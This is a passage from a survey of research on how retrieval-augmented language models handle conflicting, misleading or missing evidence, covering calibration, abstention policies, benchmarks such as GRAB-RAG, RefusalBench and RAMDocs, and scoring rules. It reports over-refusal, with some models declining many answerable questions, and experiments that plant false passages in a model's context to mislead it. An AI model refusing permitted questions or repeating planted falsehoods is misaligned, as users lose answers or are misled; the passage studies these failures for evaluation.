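In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how conflicting passages affect the confidence that models state. They gave small open models one passage containing the right answer, then added two passages, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, that supported a wrong answer. For Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, ECE rose by 32% and 35% respectively, while ROC-AUC fell by 9% and 16%. The models made more mistakes, but their average confidence stayed about the same, so a fixed confidence threshold would have let many of the extra errors through.

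Merely unhelpful passages also distorted the scores. The models stated higher confidence when the additional passages were irrelevant, or on topic but without the answer, than when they were given the correct passage alone.

Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that a model faced with contradictory passages should give the same answer and confidence that it would have given without any documents. This is a reasonable defence against planted falsehoods, but a poor rule when some passages are outdated, because the newest page is often right and the model's memory is often out of date. It would also hide a genuine dispute from the user.

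Training can make confidence respond better to evidence. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained four models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to succeed with the evidence they had. This reduced the Brier score by up to 60% on medical diagnosis and on questions that combine several facts. They studied incomplete rather than contradictory evidence, but the same test could apply to both: confidence should change when the evidence changes the chance of a right answer.

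### Modelling the disagreement directly

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, studied Fusion-in-Decoder, a model that reads 100 Wikipedia passages at once. They took questions the model answered correctly and replaced the answer in some of the passages with another name, date or place of the same type. A sensible confidence score for the original answer should almost always fall after this change. On Natural Questions, the model's confidence fell in only 48% of cases when they changed a quarter of the relevant passages, and in 52% when they changed all of them. On TriviaQA, the figures were 62% and 74%.

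One reason is that the model relied on very few passages. About 17 of the 100 passages for a typical question in Natural Questions contained the answer. When Chen and colleagues changed all but the three most influential of these, the model still gave the original answer 69% of the time. Passages that barely affect the answer are unlikely to affect the confidence score either.

Chen and colleagues therefore trained calibrators on examples with conflicting passages, so the system would abstain when the evidence supported more than one answer. The calibrators worked very well on conflicts like those in the training data, but much less well on others.

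*ERA*, a method from Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), makes the disagreement part of the model's training. It adds two small components to a language model. One estimates from the question alone, and therefore from the model's memory, whether the case is one in which the documents support an answer. The other makes the same estimate after the model has read the documents. Each divides a total of 1 among three options: supported, unsupported and unknown. More evidence for either of the first two leaves less for "unknown". The conflict score is

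conflict = (memory: supported × documents: unsupported) + (memory: unsupported × documents: supported)

Suppose the memory estimate is 0.7 supported, 0.1 unsupported and 0.2 unknown, while the document estimate is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The conflict score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.50. If the memory estimate is instead 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score falls to 0.08. ERA can therefore distinguish two confident sources that disagree from one source that has no information, which a single confidence score cannot do.

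During training, ERA gives more weight to examples with a high conflict score if the document estimate is reasonably certain. The model learns to prefer the right answer when its memory or the documents contain it, and "I don't know" when neither does. Shin and colleagues compared ERA with Divide-Then-Align (DTA), an earlier method that also trains models to abstain. The overall score in the table combines the F1 scores for answering and abstaining.

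| Model and method | F1 for answering | F1 for abstaining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, DTA | 0.422 | 0.517 | 0.465 |
| Qwen3 8B, ERA | 0.573 | 0.520 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DTA | 0.516 | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ERA | 0.600 | 0.607 | 0.604 |

ERA had the best overall score on both models, but for Qwen3 almost all of the gain came from better answers. ERA's abstentions were justified more often than DTA's (72% against 57%), but it abstained on fewer of the questions where it should have (41% against 48%).

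As it stands, ERA would not solve the Lamar problem. It treats all the retrieved passages as one source, so a contradiction between two passages may not affect the conflict score. A question counts as answerable in the training data if any passage contains the right answer, even if another passage contradicts it. The score also compares two estimates of whether an answer has support, rather than the answers themselves. Giving each document its own estimate might extend the method to conflicts between documents, but Shin and colleagues did not test this.

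### Whether a threshold carries over

A threshold that works for one kind of conflict may fail for another, because the same score can correspond to different levels of accuracy. Kamath and colleagues (2020) found such a difference between datasets, though not with conflicting documents. When their BERT model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on the model's training dataset and about 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, giving those answers would earn an average of 0.6 points each on the familiar data and lose an average of 0.1 points each on the rest.

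Their calibrator reduced the problem by training on a sample of other unfamiliar data, but the sample had to resemble the test data. Training on either TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped with the other. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. The calibrator was also poor at recognising questions that the passage could not answer. Using its score to identify them gave 54.0% accuracy, compared with 48.9% for always choosing the most common response.

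Chen and colleagues' calibrators show the same problem with conflicting passages. The researchers tested each calibrator on three kinds of conflict: artificial substitutions, answers to different readings of an AmbigQA question, and answers from Wikipedia in 2018 and 2021, using SituatedQA. For each question, the calibrator received one set of passages with a conflict and one without.

| Calibrator trained on | Artificial substitutions | AmbigQA | SituatedQA |
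|---|---|---|---|
| No added conflicts | 12.6% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Artificial substitutions | 98.6% | 13.6% | 28.6% |
| AmbigQA | 42.2% | 87.9% | 79.8% |
| SituatedQA | 37.2% | 40.4% | 92.9% |
| All three | 98.2% | 54.5% | 72.6% |

A calibrator that always answered would be right on half of the sets, so the very low scores suggest that a calibrator got credit only for handling both versions of a question correctly. The calibrator trained on artificial substitutions was almost perfect on that kind of conflict but nearly useless on AmbigQA. It may have learned to detect the edits rather than the disagreement. Training on AmbigQA's more realistic conflicts carried over well to SituatedQA, although that test set was very small. A calibrator trained on all three kinds of conflict scored far below the AmbigQA calibrator on AmbigQA.

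Newer work tries to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, set a target error rate of 15% and used questions with known answers to find a threshold to meet it. They compared several methods on two small models and two datasets, each with 100 random splits between calibration and test questions. The obvious method, taking the loosest threshold that meets the target on the calibration questions, missed the target on the test questions in 61 to 72% of the splits. A threshold based on an exact binomial bound missed it in 1 to 3%, but the system then answered 35 to 55% of the questions, compared with 56 to 67% under the obvious method.

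Lin and Dong's own method aims for a compromise, but its formula as printed would reject every answer. Going from the most confident answer down, it adds 0.85 to a running total for each wrong answer and subtracts 0.15 for each right one. The total must stay below about −0.85 from the first answer onwards, but the first answer can lower it by only 0.15. Their reported results, with error rates of about 14%, must come from a different version.

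Even with a working formula, the guarantee would assume that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's does. Lin and Dong leave changes in the source to future work. Their guarantee is also asymptotic, so it holds only as the number of calibration questions grows without limit.

When documents can conflict, the mix of questions matters as much as the number of questions. Suppose that a system meets its 15% error target with an error rate of 5% when the documents agree and 45% when they conflict, and that a quarter of its answers involve a conflict. If that share rises to half, perhaps because historians start using the system, the overall error rate rises to 25%. The guarantee then fails, although the model is no worse at either type of question. Even before the change, 45% of the answers given to a user who asked only about disputed facts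 would have been wrong.

A separate threshold for each kind of conflict would help, but this requires labelled examples of every kind and a way to tell which kind a new question involves. Even the best system that Khatri and colleagues tested on CONFLICTS misclassified 30% of the queries, and those queries would get the wrong threshold.

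## Testing the same question under different evidence

A reader may abstain often on conflicting documents for reasons unrelated to the conflict, such as obscure questions or a general tendency to abstain. A paired test rules out these explanations by asking the same question with different sets of documents. If a reader gives a date for the Lamar question when all the pages agree and abstains when one page disagrees, the change must come from the documents, provided that randomness in the reader's responses is switched off.

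*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the test design can affect the results. The study gave models with a search tool unanswerable questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. GPT-4o mini abstained on 18% of the questions for which every relevant document seemed to support an answer, and on 91% of those for which every relevant document indicated that there was none. But the two groups contained different questions, and those that turn up pages stating that the answer is unknown may be easier to recognise as unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues kept the questions fixed and added documents indicating that there was no answer to the search corpus, average abstention across six models rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The search may not have found the added documents, so a stricter test would put them directly into the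 prompt.

### Four sets of documents for each question

Yohanes Andre Setiawan built such a test, called GRAB-RAG, for *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, published in August 2026. It has 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. The reader always receives five passages:

| Evidence | The five passages | Right response |
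|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Passages that support the right answer, repeated to fill all five places | Answer |
| Degraded | Three places with supporting passages, two with related passages that lack the answer | Answer |
| Missing | Five related passages that lack the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One passage edited to support a wrong answer, four related passages that lack the answer | Abstain |

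For the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the original passage names Tami Lynn, and the edited passage is identical except that it names Anne Archer. A program made these edits by swapping in a name of the same type or by changing a year or number. It found a clean edit for only 532 of the questions, so Setiawan compared missing and misleading evidence on just those.

Those two conditions are closely matched, since they differ mainly in one passage. The supportive and misleading conditions are less comparable, because the supportive set repeats the right answer in up to five places while the misleading set gives the wrong one in a single passage. GRAB-RAG has no condition with one passage that gives the right answer and four that lack it. Such a condition would show how often readers abstain simply because only one passage supports the answer.

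The reader models were Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. Each had to fill in a fixed form with a choice between "answer" and "abstain", so no judge model had to interpret the response.

### Five policies and two error rates

Setiawan tested five ways of getting the readers to abstain:

- Plain prompt: answer using only the passages, with no advice about when to abstain.
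- Abstention instruction: the same prompt, plus an instruction to abstain if the passages do not contain enough information.
- Reasoning first: work through whether the passages are sufficient, then decide.
- Memory check: use the abstention instruction, then ask the question again without passages. If the reader gives a different answer from memory with a confidence of at least 50 out of 100, the system abstains.
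- Contradiction check: as above, but a separate small model checks whether any passage contradicts the answer from memory. If one does, the system abstains.

One error is for the reader to answer when it should abstain. The rate of this error is the share of questions the reader answers among those with missing or misleading evidence.

The opposite error is abstaining on a question that the model can answer. To measure it, GRAB-RAG defines each model's capability set as the questions it answers correctly from supportive evidence under the abstention instruction. The false abstention rate is the share of this set on which the model abstains under another policy or with degraded evidence. A model therefore isn't penalized for declining a question that it failed to answer correctly even with supportive evidence.

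This definition favours the policy used to build the set. A question enters the set only if the model answered it under the abstention instruction, so that instruction has a false abstention rate of exactly 0% on supportive evidence. But adding the instruction to the plain prompt turned 378 answers on supportive evidence into abstentions, and 173 of those answers had been right. The false abstention rate includes none of these losses. It would include them if the set were built from the plain prompt, or from questions that the model gets right under at least one policy.

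### What the instruction to abstain achieves

The table gives averages over the three models and two datasets.

| Policy | Missing: answered | Misleading: answered | Supportive: answered | Supportive: false abstentions | Degraded: false abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Abstention instruction | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Reasoning first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
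| Memory check | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Contradiction check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

With the abstention instruction, no model answered more than 1% of the questions in either dataset when the evidence was missing. One misleading passage raised the average answer rate to 41.6%. In 63% of those answers, the model repeated the planted falsehood. The rate rose in all 30 combinations of model, dataset and policy, by more than chance could explain.

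The result shows that telling models to abstain when the passages lack enough information doesn't protect against false information. It doesn't show that the models ignored the instruction, or that small models cannot abstain. A fluent passage naming Anne Archer seems to contain enough information, and the models had little else to go on, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without passages. FaithEval, the benchmark with the passage about magnetic wood, even treats following a false passage as the right response.

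The datasets also differ widely, which the average doesn't show. Under the abstention instruction, the models answered 63% of the misleading questions from Natural Questions but only 20% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing one name in HotpotQA often breaks a chain of facts, which the models may detect. A simpler explanation may be that the models were responding to missing evidence, since HotpotQA questions usually need two passages and the misleading set includes only one of them. The Natural Questions figure is therefore the better guide to how these models treat a plausible falsehood.

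Asking the models to reason first lowered the average from 41.6% to 37.8%, but the entire improvement came from Phi-4-mini, and Llama and Qwen hardly changed. On Natural Questions, the share of misleading questions Phi answered fell from 43% to 26%, but it also began to abstain on 16% of its capability set.

### What the checks against memory cost

The memory check cut the share of questions answered from 41.6% to 13.3% when the evidence was misleading, and from 79.3% to 33.4% when it was supportive. It removed 68% of the answers based on misleading evidence and 58% of those based on supportive evidence. Discarding answers at random until the rate on misleading evidence fell to 13.3% would have left about 25% of the questions with supportive evidence answered, so the memory check was only slightly more selective than random removal.

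The check works badly because the models often answer incorrectly from memory, and with high confidence. When they answered without passages, their average stated confidence was 91 out of 100. The check therefore often made a model abstain because a correct passage disagreed with its confident wrong answer. When a model declined to answer from memory, the check had no effect. Phi-4-mini declined 95% of HotpotQA questions without passages, and the check lowered its answer rate on misleading evidence only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

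The contradiction check was more selective, removing 66% of the answers on misleading evidence and 31% of those on supportive evidence. To find out how many of the remaining false abstentions came from errors in the model's memory, Setiawan reran the check for Llama on Natural Questions with the true answer in place of the remembered one. False abstentions on supportive evidence fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, and answers on misleading evidence stayed at about 7%. No real system has the true answer to compare with, but a second, independent search might provide a better comparison than the model's memory. On degraded evidence, false abstentions fell only from 63.9% to 58.3%, possibly because the checking model mistook passages that merely lacked the answer for passages that contradicted it.

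### Why AURC barely changes

The memory check removed two thirds of the answers on misleading evidence and more than half of those on supportive evidence. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, was 0.434 with the abstention instruction and 0.451 with the memory check, so a developer who looked only at AURC would miss most of this effect.

These changes partly cancel out because Setiawan calculated AURC over all four kinds of evidence together and counted a response as right if the model behaved correctly. Withholding a planted falsehood after the memory check turns a wrong response into a right one, while withholding a good answer does the opposite. Both kinds of response get a confidence of zero, so they tie at the bottom of the ranking.

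Suppose a reader answers four questions correctly with supportive evidence and the same four incorrectly with misleading evidence. Ranked from most to least confident, its answers alternate between right and wrong, starting with a right one, and the AURC is 0.40. A memory check then withholds three answers of each kind, leaving one right answer and one wrong answer, with higher confidence in the right one. The number of answers given on misleading evidence has fallen from four to one, but AURC has risen to 0.44 (averaged over possible orders of the tied abstentions).

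Many questions had no clean edit, so the misleading condition accounts for only 12% of the responses for Natural Questions and 18% for HotpotQA, which dilutes the effect further.

Calibration error is even more misleading here. With the memory check, ECE improved from 0.416 to 0.141 on supportive evidence, where the check did the most harm, and worsened from 0.739 to 0.948 on misleading evidence, where it helped. This is again because abstentions have a confidence of zero, which makes a mistaken abstention look perfectly calibrated and a correct one look like a serious failure. Reporting the two error rates separately for each kind of evidence avoids both problems.

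### When a correct answer counts as a failure

GRAB-RAG counts any answer given on misleading evidence as an error, even if it is right. A model that answers "Tami Lynn" from memory instead of using the passage about Anne Archer is scored the same as one that repeats the falsehood.

For these three models the rule makes little difference. Using the published breakdown of answers, we can recalculate the error rates with correct answers removed:

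| Policy | Any answer is an error | Only wrong answers are errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.2% | 55.8% |
| Abstention instruction | 41.6% | 40.3% |
| Memory check | 13.3% | 12.3% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 13.5% |

The ranking of the policies stays the same, but the rule could produce absurd results for a model with a much better memory. If a model ignored every planted falsehood, answered 70% of the questions correctly from memory and abstained on the rest, the rule would give it an error rate of 70%, well above the small models' 41.6%. Under a scheme that gives a point for each right answer, the same model would score 0.70, whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

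The rule is defensible in this test because the prompt told the models to use only the passages. A user who checks the sources for "Tami Lynn" would find only a passage that names someone else. For a search assistant that may also use its own knowledge, it would be fairer to count correct answers separately, as Setiawan does in his breakdown, and leave them out of the error rate.

The larger limitation is that the documents in GRAB-RAG never contradict each other. One passage gives a false answer and the other four give none, so the reader could not detect the false answer by comparing them. The results also come from small, compressed models that run on a home computer, and larger models may behave differently.

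### RefusalBench and 176 ways to spoil the evidence

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested over 30 models on a much wider range of defects. They took questions that leading models had answered correctly and used language models to rewrite each question or its documents. The 176 rewriting instructions covered six categories: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions or predictions. For example, a rewrite might create a contradiction by giving a company's revenue as $10 million in one sentence and $12 million in another.

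Each category has three intensities. At low intensity, the reader should be able to resolve the problem and answer. At medium and high intensity, it should refuse and choose a code that names the problem. A reader that refuses at any sign of trouble will therefore fail the low-intensity items.

Four language models wrote the altered items, and an item entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. An expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample from the single-passage version (1,600 items) and 88.3% of a sample from the version with ten passages per question (1,506 items). Starting from questions the models could answer serves the same purpose as GRAB-RAG's capability set, and using the same set for every model makes scores easier to compare. However, the sampling did not keep a matching low, medium and high version of every question, so the pairing is looser.

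Muhamed and colleagues ran their tests in June and July 2025, so the models are well behind those of December 2026. The table shows how often five of them refused:

| Model | One passage: should answer | One passage: should refuse | Ten passages: should answer | Ten passages: should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 95.7% | 89.1% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7% | 89.9% | 53.6% | 70.3% |
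| Claude 4 Sonnet | 32.2% | 89.1% | 26.4% | 53.0% |
| Nova Premier | 29.3% | 84.3% | 20.7% | 46.3% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 78.5% | 32.9% | 52.1% |

A reader that ignored the quality of the evidence would refuse equally often in both cases. GPT-4o came close to this with ten passages, where its refusal rates differed by only five percentage points. It missed very few defects, mainly because it refused almost everything. Claude 4 Sonnet's difference of 27 points was the largest of the nine leading models on this version, even though it answered nearly half of the questions it should have refused.

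### Noticing a problem and naming it

RefusalBench separately scores whether a model notices that something is wrong and whether it gives the right reason. With one passage, GPT-4o refused nearly all the defective items but gave the right reason in only 54.1% of those refusals. Models often defaulted to "missing information". On average, they gave this reason for 82% of the single-passage items whose evidence had the wrong level of detail.

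The strictest score, which Muhamed and colleagues call refusal accuracy, requires the model to refuse and to name the right problem. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest with one passage (73.0%) but only 36.1% with ten. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with ten passages (47.4%), but it also refused more than half of the questions it should have answered. Allowing Claude 4 Sonnet to reason more changed its single-passage score by at most about one percentage point.

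Contradictions were among the easier problems to recognise in a single passage. Across the nine leading models, the average responses at medium and high intensity were:

| Response to a contradiction | One passage | Ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| Refused and named the contradiction | 82.7% | 42.2% |
| Refused for another reason | 5.0% | 13.7% |
| Answered | 12.3% | 44.2% |

With ten passages, the models answered more often than they identified the contradiction. The number of passages may not be the reason, because the two versions also use different questions from different datasets. The single-passage version has short factual questions with Wikipedia passages, while the other has questions about finance, health, law and similar subjects that need longer answers. To isolate the effect of length, an evaluator would have to add irrelevant passages around the single-passage contradictions.

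Scores varied widely between models. With ten passages, DeepSeek-R1 named 68.6% of the contradictions, Claude 4 Sonnet 25.1% and Nova Premier 23.4%. Greater intensity did not always make contradictions easier to recognise. With one passage, o4-mini named 82% of them at medium intensity and 62% at high intensity, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rate fell from 93% to 86%. The intensity labels describe how severe the defect is meant to be, not necessarily how hard it is to spot.

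The score depends on what counts as correct. A response that reports both revenue figures and points out the discrepancy would count as an answer, and therefore as an error. Some of the 44.2% could be such responses, although the prompt told the models to reply with only a code when the documents contradicted each other.

### Adding a document that disagrees

In 2024, Park and Lee came closer to a paired test of inter-document conflict. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from five Wikipedia passages, then added a model-written passage that supported a different answer. They kept the original passages, so the model could compare the two sides. The table shows how the added passage affected the correct answers on Natural Questions. The last column comes from a separate test in which the prompt asked the models to look for conflicts.

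| Model | Kept the right answer | Switched to the planted answer | Gave another response | Reported the conflict when asked to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 74.8% | 16.1% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.0% | 18.6% | 7.4% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.3% | 25.6% | 6.1% | 35.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 57.9% | 33.5% | 8.7% | 34.0% |

GPT-4o mini kept the most correct answers of the four models but reported the fewest conflicts. So a model can resist a false document without telling the user that the documents disagree, and a test that records only the final answer would miss this.

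Some answers may change just because the prompt is longer. Park and Lee checked for this in a related experiment by adding a random passage from another question. GPT-4o mini kept 97.3% of its right answers to answerable questions. The prompt was slightly different, but the result suggests that most of the changes in the table came from the added passage's content. Any paired test should include a control like this.

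Their design leaves three important things uncontrolled. They always added one passage, but the number of original passages supporting the right answer varied between questions. The planted passage had no identified source that a reader could judge, and its position was random. A full paired test would vary each of these separately. For the Lamar question, it might look like this:

| What changes | Example | Should the response change? |
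|---|---|---|
| Number of documents per side | One page gives June 17, 2003, or four pages do | Only if the extra pages are independent of one another |
| Source quality | The 2003 date comes from a record label or from an anonymous forum | Yes, if one source is in a better position to know |
| Order | The page with the 2003 date comes first or last | No |

The order test is practical because it needs no answer key. Designers disagree about whether a reader should abstain or present both sides, but no defensible rule makes the choice depend on which page comes first. If a reader abstains with one order and gives a confident date with the other, at least one response is wrong.

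The number of documents is harder to interpret. Four websites that copied the same mistake provide little more evidence than one, so a reader that simply follows the majority should not get full credit. The test would need some sets of pages with independent reporting and others with obvious copies.

Crossing all three factors produces a large test. Six documents can be divided between two dates in five ways, and with two assignments of the better source and two orders, each question has 20 versions. For 200 questions, that means 4,000 responses per model, not counting the versions in which all documents agree or none gives a date. Those versions are needed to show whether the reader abstains too often when there is no conflict.

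Several studies have tested parts of this design. In 2022, Chen and colleagues changed the answer in a growing share of passages, but they measured how an older model's confidence changed, not whether a current reader model abstained. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) isolates source quality by pairing equally plausible but conflicting facts and attributing them to sources such as newspapers, government bodies and social media.

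*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) varies the number of sources on each side and their apparent quality. In each test, a model reads a workplace conversation in which four sources estimate the same quantity, such as the prevalence of a disease. Between zero and three of the other sources agree with the one under study. That source may give only a bare claim, or it may add a plausible method, impossible statistics, or irrelevant jargon. The model must give a single estimate, so the experiment can show which source persuades it but not whether it would have abstained.

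The closest match is *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), which tests six open-weight models on biomedical questions with correct, incorrect and mixed evidence. Reversing the order of the correct and contradictory documents changed the models' answers and their confidence. If a system abstains below a fixed confidence threshold, a different search ranking could therefore decide whether the user gets an answer. In the hardest conditions, an abstention score that accounted for the disagreement was better than raw confidence at identifying which questions were safer to answer.

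## Scoring answers that list several possibilities

A response that gives several answers can be partly right. Graders score it by comparing its answers with an answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark accepts. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, use the question "In which year was Michael Jordan born?" One document gives 1963 (answer A), for the basketball player. Another gives 1956 (B), for a professor of the same name. A third wrongly gives 1998 (C) for the basketball player. The key contains A and B.

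Three measures describe the match between the response and the key:

precision = accepted answers in the response ÷ all answers in the response

recall = accepted answers in the response ÷ all answers in the key

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Strict set match is simpler. It gives 1 if the response contains every accepted answer and no false one, and 0 otherwise.

| Response | Precision | Recall | F1 | Strict set match |
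|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under F1, a reader that copies every year from the documents scores higher than one that gives a single correct year, even though the copied years include a false one. Strict set match removes this advantage, but it gives the incomplete answer A the same score as the false answer C.

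Some benchmarks use rules between these two. *ScalableRAG* (2026) starts from 1 and subtracts 1/n for each missing or extra answer, where n is the number of answers in the key. "A" and "A, B and C" then both score 0.5. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), which uses questions about a company's internal documents, scores a response by the share of required facts it contains, or 0 if it contradicts the key. Under that rule, "A" would score 0.5, and "A, B and C" would score 0 if the judge model treats 1998 as a contradiction.

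The rules also differ in how much guessing they encourage. Suppose the key has two answers and A is certain to be one of them. A reader that adds a second candidate to A raises its expected F1 if that candidate has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Under the *ScalableRAG* rule, the chance must exceed one half. Under strict set match, any chance above zero is enough, because "A" alone scores 0.

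All of this assumes that several answers are valid. If the key for the Lamar question contained only July 2, 2011, a response listing all three dates would have an F1 of 0.5, and one listing that date and one other would have 0.67. In the terms used earlier for two-sided answers, F1 sets the credit b at 0.67 and the error penalty L at 0, though it lowers the credit as the list gets longer.

### AmbigQA, ASQA and AmbigDocs

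*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known early benchmark with sets of answers. Crowd workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. For example, a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out has two answers: November 4, 2001, for the London premiere, and November 16, 2001, for the general release. Two workers answered each development and test question separately, and another worker reviewed their answers unless they matched exactly. The main score is F1, with a list of acceptable spellings for each answer. Two other scores also require the system to rewrite the question to fit each answer.

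Finding every answer was hard even for the workers. When Min and colleagues scored one worker's answers against another's, F1 was 60.8. After the review stage, agreement was much better, with an F1 of 89.0 between workers and the researchers on a sample of 50 questions. The best system of the time reached 42.3 on the development questions. It mostly failed by leaving out answers, with a precision of 49.6% and a recall of 25.3% on questions that had several.

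A bare list of answers doesn't explain why there are several. For *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022), trained annotators therefore wrote a paragraph for each of 6,316 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. They saw the known short answers and had to connect them and explain the ambiguity. One score counts how many of the short answers appear word for word in a system's response. Another, Disambig-F1, uses a small question-answering model to try to answer each interpretation of the question from the response.

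Despite its name, Disambig-F1 mainly measures recall, as Stelmakh and colleagues caution. A false extra answer lowers it only if it confuses the small model. Long responses therefore have an advantage. A system that simply returned one Wikipedia passage, averaging 197 words, included 45.0% of the short answers. The best model that wrote its own answer from retrieved passages included 41.0% in 72 words. To offset this, the overall score combines Disambig-F1 with ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely the wording follows the annotators' paragraphs:

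DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

The written answers scored higher on this measure, 33.7 against 28.1, but people who compared responses to 45 questions rated the two systems about equally.

Neither AmbigQA nor ASQA fixes the documents that the reader receives, so a low score may be due to poor retrieval. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) supplies the documents. The team used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages to find passages about different people, places or things that share a name. Language models then wrote a question that each passage answers differently and extracted the answers. The dataset has 36,098 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. In a manual check of 100, about 6% had a fault.

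Their main score, entity-answer recall, requires the response to connect each answer with the right subject. For each answer in the key, it multiplies the share of the answer's words that appear in the response by the share of the subject's identifying words that appear there, then averages the results. One question asks when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama 2 7B attributed both terms to one senator. The dates alone would give that response an F1 of 1, but its entity-answer recall is 0 because it includes neither first name.

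When GPT-4 received only relevant passages, it recalled 0.63 of the answers' words on average, but its entity-answer recall was 0.47. The other models also scored below 0.5 on entity-answer recall, but all of them reached 0.70 to 0.80 when given one passage at a time. So the models could find each answer but had trouble distinguishing the subjects. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's share of complete answers by 20 percentage points, to 58%.

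Lee and colleagues also sorted responses into five categories: complete, partial, ambiguous (one answer without its subject), merged (several answers without proper subjects) and no answer. They consider merged answers the most harmful, but the merged answer about Senator Grundy has the same entity-answer recall as "I don't know". The categories are therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

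### RAMDocs: valid answers mixed with false ones

In AmbigDocs, every answer in the relevant passages is valid, so a reader can do well by listing them all. RAMDocs, by Wang and colleagues, makes that strategy fail. It has 500 questions from AmbigDocs, each with one to three valid answers. The researchers searched the web for more documents so that one to three documents support each valid answer. They then added up to two documents with the right answer replaced by a plausible wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. Questions have an average of 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer, 0.6 contain misinformation and 1.1 are noise.

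Wang and colleagues use strict set match, which passes a response only if it includes every valid answer and none of the false ones. They compared four methods. The first gives the model no documents, and the second puts them all into one prompt. The third, Astute RAG, is an earlier method that groups the documents with passages the model writes from memory, then picks the answer from the most reliable group. The fourth is their own method, MADAM-RAG, which gives each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies debate for up to three rounds, and an aggregator, another call to the model, combines their answers.

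| Model | No documents | One prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 20.8% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 13.0% | 28.0% |

With a single prompt, the same models scored between 41.2% and 54.2% on a sample of AmbigDocs, so the false, irrelevant and unevenly distributed documents made the task much harder. The debate raised every model's score, but Llama's gain over a single prompt was nine questions out of 500, which could be chance.

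The scores are low partly because the rule is strict. After one round of debate, Llama's F1 on RAMDocs was 68.6%, about twice its strict score after the full debate, so many of its responses must have been partly right. Its precision after three rounds was also 68.6%, so almost a third of the answers in a typical response were not valid. Wang and colleagues argue that including misinformation may do more harm than missing a valid answer, but strict set match gives a response zero for either mistake.

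Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of uneven support, using Llama and 200 questions with two valid answers. One answer always had one supporting document, while the other had one, two or three, and there was no misinformation or noise. As the imbalance grew, the scores of the single prompt and Astute RAG fell, by up to 8% for the single prompt. Wang and colleagues explain that the model increasingly gave only the better-supported answer. MADAM-RAG declined less, probably because a separate copy of the model argues for each document. Average F1 would barely change, falling by less than three points, because a response that drops one of two valid answers still scores 0.67.

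Misinformation had a much larger effect. In another set of 200 questions, two valid answers each had one supporting document, and the researchers added one to three documents supporting a false answer. The scores of the single prompt and Astute RAG both fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score also fell, but it was still higher than theirs.

The hardest version of this test may require an answer the documents cannot provide. If three pages give a little-known person's birth year as 1998 and one gives 1963, the text may not show which is right. A reader could pass by remembering the answer, spotting a clumsy edit or guessing correctly. A careful reader would report both years or decline to choose, and would score 0.

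The models in these tests date from 2024. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) uses RAMDocs to test newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it measures how well they remove contradictory snippets from a collection, so its results do not update the scores above.

### ConfRAG: what each source claims

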